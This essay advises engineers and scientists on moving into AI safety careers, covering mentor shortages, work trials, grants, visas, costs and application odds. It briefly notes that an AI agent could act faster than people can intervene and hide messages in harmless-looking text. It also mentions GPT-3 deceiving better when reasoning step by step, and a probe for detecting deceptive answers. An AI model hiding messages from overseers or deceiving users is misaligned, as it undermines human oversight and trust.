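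Hiring research managers is a cheaper way to get more out of existing supervisors. They don't have to be great researchers, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes them as particularly hard to find. If a manager's help let each senior researcher guide four juniors instead of three, the 200 researchers in the example could take 533 new juniors a year instead of 400. But somebody still has to judge the science. A manager can notice that a junior has made no progress for three weeks, but may not know whether the experiment was a bad idea.

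Organisations also need generalists, such as programme managers, recruiters and heads of operations. A good head of operations may let an organisation hire several more researchers. Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but employers reject nearly all of them because they want both professional experience and a good understanding of AI safety. Most candidates have only one of the two.

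Few programmes train generalists. Constellation and Kairos, an organisation that supports student AI safety groups, planned a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists in summer 2026. This could help an engineer who has run large projects and would be happy to stop coding, but it does little for someone who wants to do research. Even a better-run organisation can't take on many juniors if nobody has time to guide them.

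New organisations could also create junior jobs. MATS says that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded an organisation. However, a new organisation needs a founder with a good research agenda, who may have been supervising juniors elsewhere. Small groups also tend to hire a few people to carry out the founder's plan, and have little time to train them.

Whether founding more organisations would help depends on what the field is short of. In the discussion of *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a post about how hard it is to find a place, one commenter argued that the field doesn't have enough money for more senior jobs. Others thought money was fairly plentiful and the field was short of mentors and people to assess applicants. Teichman's interviews support the second view, at least for established technical organisations, though a talented founder without a grant would probably still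 say that money is short.

### Shorter trials and better references

Some organisations Teichman interviewed wanted work trials of about four weeks, solely to decide whom to hire. They thought these would let them assess four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. The estimate looks optimistic, because only three four-week trials fit in the time of one 12-week fellowship. The rest of the gain would have to come from supervising each candidate less, or from a comparison with longer programmes.

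Other organisations wanted more time, because they found that even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Both groups may be right about their own jobs, since four weeks is probably enough to see whether an engineer can work in a codebase, but not whether they can choose a good research question. An employed engineer would also find it hard to take four weeks off for a job they might not get.

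Standard references from mentors would cost less. Mentors would assess each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence in a form that employers could compare. This would help most if mentors were honest about weak fellows, but a mentor who likes a fellow and wants them to find work has a reason to be generous. If every assessment is excellent, employers will ignore them, as they ignore professors' letters. The references also wouldn't help people who never got into a fellowship.

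*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests some improvements for rejected applicants that would take little effort. A programme could tell applicants when they met its standard and missed out only for lack of space, and suggest similar programmes that are still open. Those who came very close could go straight to another programme's interviews. These changes would save many hours of repeated applications. But better selection and references only change who gets the existing junior places. They create more places only if they save senior researchers time and those researchers spend it on guidance.

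### Starting work without permission

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* was written by someone who began moving into AI safety in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. The post recommends that people who can motivate themselves and have enough savings instead choose a risk they want to reduce and one to three promising ways of reducing it, find out who already works on them, and offer those people specific help. The help can be as small as fixing mistakes on an organisation's website.

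The approach has worked for at least one person. Bryce Robertson volunteered for Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs a collection of online resources about AI safety, and did so well that its previous leader handed the organisation over to him. An engineer who fixes a real problem also lets a possible employer see their work, which is the kind of evidence that Teichman's interviewees trust most.

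The most obvious objection to unpaid work is that people with children, student debt or no family support can't afford it, as several commenters pointed out. One recommended having enough savings to last at least six months, and preferably a year, beyond the planned unpaid period. Another thought it could be insulting for an organisation to reject someone and then suggest that they do the work for free. Defenders of unpaid work replied that applications are unpaid too, and that the same hours might be better spent on a project. That is a good reason for someone who spends ten hours a week on applications to work on a project instead, but a poor reason to leave a job.

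Commenters also worried that inexperienced people could damage a cause without realising it, for example by lobbying politicians. The risk is usually smaller in engineering, where a maintainer can reject a bad change. But reviewing changes takes time, so unsolicited help can add to the workload of people who are already too busy to supervise. Inspect Evals no longer accepts code from contributors it hasn't approved in advance.

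Most engineers can combine the two approaches. Some commenters suggested working on a project for four to eight hours a week alongside a job, and one proposed spending about 80% of available time on projects and 20% on applying for roles that fit well.

### Coming through an ordinary career

Advisers at 80,000 Hours agree that the shortage of mentors makes it less valuable for one more person to try to enter technical safety. But in an undated reply to someone frustrated by the shortage, they said it is much milder for people who come through ordinary academic or software careers than for those who rely on fellowships run by the effective-altruism community. They also recommend the ordinary routes because the skills are useful elsewhere if a safety job never appears. An engineer could move into information security, advise policymakers or donate part of a good salary.

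The advice to start in an ordinary engineering job makes sense if supervision is the main constraint. Engineers at a bank or a cloud company make their early mistakes there, and senior colleagues review their code, so a safety organisation has less to teach them later. METR's cloud infrastructure job, for example, requires eight years of experience but no background in AI safety. Ordinary engineering experience helps less with research jobs, where employers also want evidence of judgment about experiments.

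The reply may also predate capable coding agents. If ordinary software companies stop training juniors for the same reasons as safety organisations, recent graduates will face a similar bottleneck there. That would matter much less to engineers who already have several years of experience.

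## Planning a move from a given background

An engineer's best first step depends on their current work. A security engineer can often start applying right away, while a backend developer or a physicist usually needs to learn or demonstrate something first.

### Software engineers

Software engineers already know how to test code, review other people's work and keep large systems running. They usually lack a feel for how language models behave and the statistics needed to tell a real result from noise. 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for empirical research jobs right away, even without machine-learning experience. Parts of its guide date from 2023, though, and competition has grown since.

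The quickest test of fit is to write one small evaluation in Inspect, run it on two models and read every transcript, which takes a few weekends. The most likely first jobs are in infrastructure at an evaluation organisation or on a safeguards team at an AI company. People who have led projects could also become research managers.

*Deco's quick takes* describes how one iOS engineer approached the move into AI safety. He was 36 and had recently moved into image classification when he lost his job. He received a good severance package and gave himself 12 months. At ARBOx, a short bootcamp in Oxford, he was often the weaker partner in pair programming, so he spent the next four weeks studying PyTorch and linear algebra. While applying to SPAR, he noticed he couldn't get excited about reading and writing papers, and decided engineering suited him better than research.

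In February 2026 he rewrote MORU Bench, a test of moral reasoning under uncertainty, for Inspect Evals. The project took three weeks, and the maintainers accepted his code. Writing tools to a specification felt close to his old job and suited him better than anything else he had tried, though it was perhaps not quite as much fun as iOS work. He was less sure it was useful, because some people had told him that capability tests mostly help companies improve capabilities. Inspect Evals has since closed to new outside contributors, so anyone trying a similar project would have to publish the code themselves.

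### Machine-learning engineers

Machine-learning engineers can already train models, debug them and keep track of experiments. The habit they most often have to change is trying to raise a score, because much safety research is about whether the score measures what it seems to. They also need a view on which risks matter and how an experiment would help address them.

A good way for engineers to test whether they would like safety research is to reproduce one published result on a small open-weight model and then change one thing. Ten student models for a subliminal-learning experiment, for example, would cost about $60 in GPU time. An engineer who wants to know why the effect disappears at one setting will probably like the work, while someone who loses interest once the numbers match the paper may not.

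Moving into AI safety also affects an engineer's CV. *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, an older piece of advice, says that replications are fine to share but interest few people. Daniel Ziegler agreed, and also suggested writing rough implementations of several papers without trying to match their performance.

The most likely first jobs are as a research engineer on a company's safety team or at the UK AI Security Institute. An engineer with no safety work to show may need a fellowship first. ERA's *Our Fellows* describes Kyle O'Brien, an engineer at Microsoft for five years, who started doing research on nights and weekends in 2022. He went full-time only after years of part-time research, when he was out of a job. He then had a contract with the UK institute and EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, and became an ERA fellow.

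### Security engineers

Security engineers have the shortest route. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* argues that most people find it much easier to learn the AI they need than security, because the AI knowledge is mostly conceptual. It says demand is greatest in infrastructure security, hardware and verification (checking that companies and countries keep to agreements about AI).

For security engineers, the main new idea is that the attacker may be the model. An AI agent can have access to more systems than any single employee, act faster than people can intervene, and hide messages in text that looks harmless. They may also have to get used to colleagues who know little about security and can't give them much feedback.

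The easiest way for engineers to test whether they can already get hired is to apply for two or three jobs now. 80,000 Hours thinks experienced people might get hired faster than they expect, though it gives no figures. Someone who wants to try the work first could look for a scheme like the *AI Security Fellowship*, a four-month remote programme for experienced professionals that can be done part-time. Anthropic said that reported vulnerabilities, bug bounties and open-source contributions, among other things, strengthen an application to its own security fellowship, and many security engineers already have these.

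Likely first jobs include protecting model weights at an AI company, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) at an evaluation organisation, and AI control research at a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. The right to work in the United States or Britain helps a lot, as does being able to get a security clearance.

### Computational scientists

Physicists, neuroscientists and biologists bring statistics, experimental design and practice with questions that have no known answers. They often lack experience with large shared codebases, and AI models can be harder to study than the models they are used to. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Kyungeun Lim (2026) writes that the data in her earlier work was mostly scalar and the models manageable. With transformers, even finding a clean, controlled set-up is hard.

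Lim has a physics doctorate from Columbia, did postdoctoral research at Yale and then worked in industrial data science, according to ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*. For her ERA project, she studied how to tell whether "unlearning" removes dangerous knowledge from a model or only stops the model from revealing it. This is a measurement problem, so it suits an experimental physicist.

The easiest way for a scientist to test a move is to spend a few weekends applying a method they already know to a small open-weight model. Adam Shai, an experimental neuroscientist, had repeatedly failed to apply computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction, to brain data. He left academia around the start of 2024 and took the theory into AI research with support from PIBBSS, a programme that brings scientists from other fields into AI safety. Later that year he and Paul Riechers founded a research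 organisation, Simplex. In *Some personal reflections on the last year, and some thoughts for next*, he writes that he wished he had moved sooner but had underestimated how hard it would be to raise money. He also had a small daughter and had worried about supporting his family.

Most scientists will probably start with a paid fellowship, then take a research job on an interpretability team or in a small organisation. Clarke modelled cancer at University College London before he moved into AI safety. He was a PIBBSS fellow from June to December 2024, then worked under Alex Cloud on gradient routing, a way of confining what a model learns to chosen parts of its network. His PIBBSS mentor, Joseph Bloom, has a double degree in computational biology and statistics. Bloom had already gone through ARENA and MATS, and now heads the UK institute's Model Transparency team, according to MATS's *Joseph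 Bloom*.

### How Jay Bailey got in

Jay Bailey's route is unusually well documented, including the parts that went badly. He was a software engineer in Brisbane with three and a half years' experience and a degree from a university ranked around 1,000th in the world, and he had completed half of an online machine learning course.

1. In 2022 he got a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to study full-time. He had named 50%, 75% and 100% of his salary as possible amounts, and the fund paid 75%. *Reflections on my 5 month alignment upskilling grant* records about 20 hours of real work a week, against the 25 he had planned.
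2. In early 2023 he spent two months in Berkeley at MATS, under Owain Evans, and got little done. Bailey (2024), in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, blames a vague goal. He had wanted to get into MATS more than he had wanted to do any particular research.
3. He turned to interpretability and entered a two-week research sprint for a second MATS place. His partner did most of the work in the first week, they split up, and Bailey gave up a few days later. He had already accepted six months' funding for an interpretability project.
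4. He spent that time helping Joseph Bloom, mostly with engineering.
5. Towards the end of 2023 he applied for evaluation jobs. Apollo Research turned him down late in its process, and the British government taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute hired him.
6. He moved to London, stayed 18 months, and then joined Arcadia Impact to work on Inspect Evals. He was the person who reviewed Deco's code.

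The fourth step is a good example for engineers who work with stronger researchers. Bailey imagined that Bloom could do five times as much research as he could, but only twice as much engineering. On those figures, a day of engineering by Bailey saves Bloom half a day, in which Bloom can do as much research as Bailey could in two and a half days. Bailey is worse at both jobs, but he adds far more by doing the engineering than by doing research himself, as long as explaining the tasks to him doesn't use up the time he saves.

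Bailey might also have saved himself most of a year. Beth Barnes, whose evaluation group became METR, had offered to take him at MATS too, but he didn't know that her group was testing GPT-4 because he hadn't talked to either mentor before choosing.

### The people who stopped

Most published cases are successes, because people who get a new job have a story to tell and an audience for it, while those who give up tend to return to their old careers without writing about the attempt. Bailey wrote about his mistakes partly to correct for this.

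A few people have published accounts of failure. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is by a researcher who had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds then refused further grants, and the researcher knew of no alignment organisation that would hire someone remotely. The more recent *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by a developer of about five years who took a master's degree in Canada to move into AI policy, applied widely and didn't get a single interview. The developer saw a clear need and assumed that somebody would be hiring for it, a mistake that is easy to repeat in technical work, even though the job market is different. Knowledgeable people had also kept saying "wow, you sound super-qualified", but they risked nothing by saying it.

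*New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* (2026) is based partly on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field. For seven of them, carrying on no longer felt sustainable. This isn't a failure rate, because most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems, which probably attracted frustrated people, and many weren't engineers.

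It helps to choose a stopping point before starting. Bailey had planned to leave if he couldn't find a job and twice failed to get funding.

### A year of time and money

One engineer who works in the field from Christchurch, New Zealand, advises people to expect about a year of learning and job hunting. Some career advisers think driven people can do it in three months. A product manager in finance with two young daughters took 18 months, while keeping his job, to get hired as a research manager at MATS. Ten of his earlier applications had not led to an interview. He took a large pay cut, after agreeing with his wife on the lowest income they could accept.

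In an invented example, an engineer takes home £4,800 a month and spends £3,000. Ignoring changes in tax, a year would cost:

| Arrangement | Income given up | Taken from savings |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid study and job hunting | £57,600 | £36,000 |
| A grant at 75% of pay | £14,400 | None |
| A four-day week at 80% of pay | £11,520 | None |
| Evenings and weekends | None | None |

Anyone choosing the first option also needs a reserve. Six more months of living costs would bring the savings required to £54,000.

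Moving to a four-day week looks like the best trade-off. Bailey studied for roughly 440 hours over five months, and an engineer with one free eight-hour day a week could match that in 55 weeks. The engineer would lose a fifth as much income as in an unpaid year and would still have a job at the end. Studying in the evenings costs even less, but few people with small children can keep it up for a year.

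80,000 Hours suggests applying to Coefficient Giving for a grant. The official guidance for Bailey's grant was to spend an hour or two on the application, but he took a bit longer and agonised for days over how much to ask for. Three of the 18 people in *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* got a transition grant or a paid fellowship, and one who had made the move called the grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

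### Place and visas

Most of the work is in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Living there makes it easier to meet people who might later hire or recommend a newcomer. Remote jobs exist. Bailey has done his work for Arcadia from Australia, but he had already spent 18 months in London.

Remote work is harder for beginners. In Bailey's research sprint, his partner's working day came first and his own last, so he was always a day behind. Some employers also hold in-person work tests lasting several days, which require travel, time off and sometimes a visa. A reasonable compromise is to study at home and spend two weeks in one of the two cities, with a project to discuss and meetings arranged beforehand.

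Visa rules can determine the order of the steps in a move. Anthropic can sponsor visas for many full-time employees but not for its fellows. An engineer in Brazil therefore can't use the fellowship as a way into the company, but could apply for a full-time job there directly or go to MATS in Berkeley on a J-1 visa. METR and the UK AI Security Institute can also sponsor staff, although some of the institute's jobs require security vetting. It makes sense to check these requirements before choosing what to study, because they may rule out the programme an engineer is preparing for.

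### Six applications

Suppose an engineer applies to six fellowships or jobs and has a 5% chance at each. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one offer is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

With a 3% chance at each, it is

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%

MATS accepts about 5% of applicants on average, but Lim puts ERA's acceptance rate below 1%, and one organisation received 670 applications for a single post, according to *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*.

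The six organisations' decisions aren't independent, because they all see the same CV, referees and gaps. Many also look for the same signals. Five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions that favour people who already know the community, such as which events a candidate has attended. An outsider who does badly on those questions at one organisation will probably do badly on them at others.

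To see how much this matters, suppose that one applicant in five has a 21% chance everywhere and the other four have a 1% chance everywhere. The average is still 5%, and nobody knows which kind they are. The chance of at least one offer from six applications is then

0.2 × (1 − 0.79⁶) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 20%

Sending more applications also helps less when the decisions are correlated. Twelve give this applicant a 28% chance of at least one success, compared with 46% if the decisions were independent. After six rejections, the chance that the applicant is one of the stronger kind falls from 20% to 6%, and the chance that the seventh application succeeds falls from 5% to about 2%. It would be better to improve the application first, for instance by getting a referee in the field or finishing a project, than to send the same one to six more places.

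Real hiring decisions also involve a lot of luck, so six rejections are weaker evidence than in this example. Apollo rejected Bailey shortly before the British taskforce hired him.

All this is a strong argument against leaving a job before getting an offer. If a year allows two rounds of six applications, the engineer in the example has a 72% chance of ending it with no offer and £36,000 less in savings. Applying while employed takes evenings and some holiday, and fellowships usually announce decisions early enough for people to give notice afterwards. Leaving first is more reasonable for someone with a grant, a severance package or an employer who will take them back.

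### Public work that persuades

A hiring team may spend only 30 seconds to five minutes on an application, so the first paragraph of a public project's write-up should give the question, the result and the main reason to believe that result.

In an invented example, an engineer tests a published probe that detects deceptive answers with 92% accuracy. She notices that the deceptive answers in the dataset are longer, and finds that counting words alone gets 88%. She then builds a test set in which the lengths match, runs the probe again with five random seeds and publishes every score. This is more persuasive than a polished dashboard covering 12 models, because she has found an ordinary explanation for the probe's accuracy that others missed, and it matters to anyone who uses the probe.

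Code alone is weaker evidence of skill than it used to be, because an AI agent may have written it. Recruiters have met applicants who couldn't talk about the experience on their CVs. A short account of what went wrong and why the applicant chose one design over another is harder to fake, and interviewers can ask about it. BorisTheBrave (2025), in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, published the dead ends from a sabbatical as well as the projects that worked. Such a list can show a hiring team how quickly someone recognises that an idea is failing.

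General advice to "build something" isn't much use. One product specialist with ten years' experience heard it often, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. An engineer is better off asking a particular team what it needs, building that, and sending the result to the person who requested it. If that person uses it, the engineer has a possible reference as well as a project.

Researchers need advice before publishing some results. At MATS, Bailey and a colleague took a day or two to show that GPT-3 was better at deception when it reasoned step by step. Evans asked them not to publish because he feared that publication would help others make models more capable. Bailey disagreed but accepted the decision.

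### Staying in the present career

Many engineers are better off staying in their current field, at least for now. They include those who disliked the test project, can't afford a gap in income, or are a year or two away from the seniority that safety organisations want.

Donating money can also do as much good as taking a job. Suppose a job costs the employer £100,000 a year and the next candidate would do it 90% as well. An engineer who takes the job adds about £10,000 worth of work a year, and could match that by staying in their current job and donating £10,000 each year.

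Comparing the value of donations with that of direct work is crude, because money can't easily buy what the field lacks most. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* describes a significant increase in philanthropic funding, but also senior management and operations jobs that organisations struggle to fill. An engineer who would be one of many similar applicants may do more good by donating, but one who has managed teams at a fast-growing company should probably apply for these senior jobs.

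Part-time help is most useful when it supplies a skill the organisation lacks. Many small safety groups have few people with practical security experience, so a security engineer could prevent a serious leak by spending a Saturday checking one group's access controls at the group's request.

Promising to donate extra pay can also help people check their motives. When Bailey was considering a job at a frontier AI company, he promised people close to him that he would give away whatever it paid above his other options. He had no offer yet, but he almost immediately became much less interested in the job.
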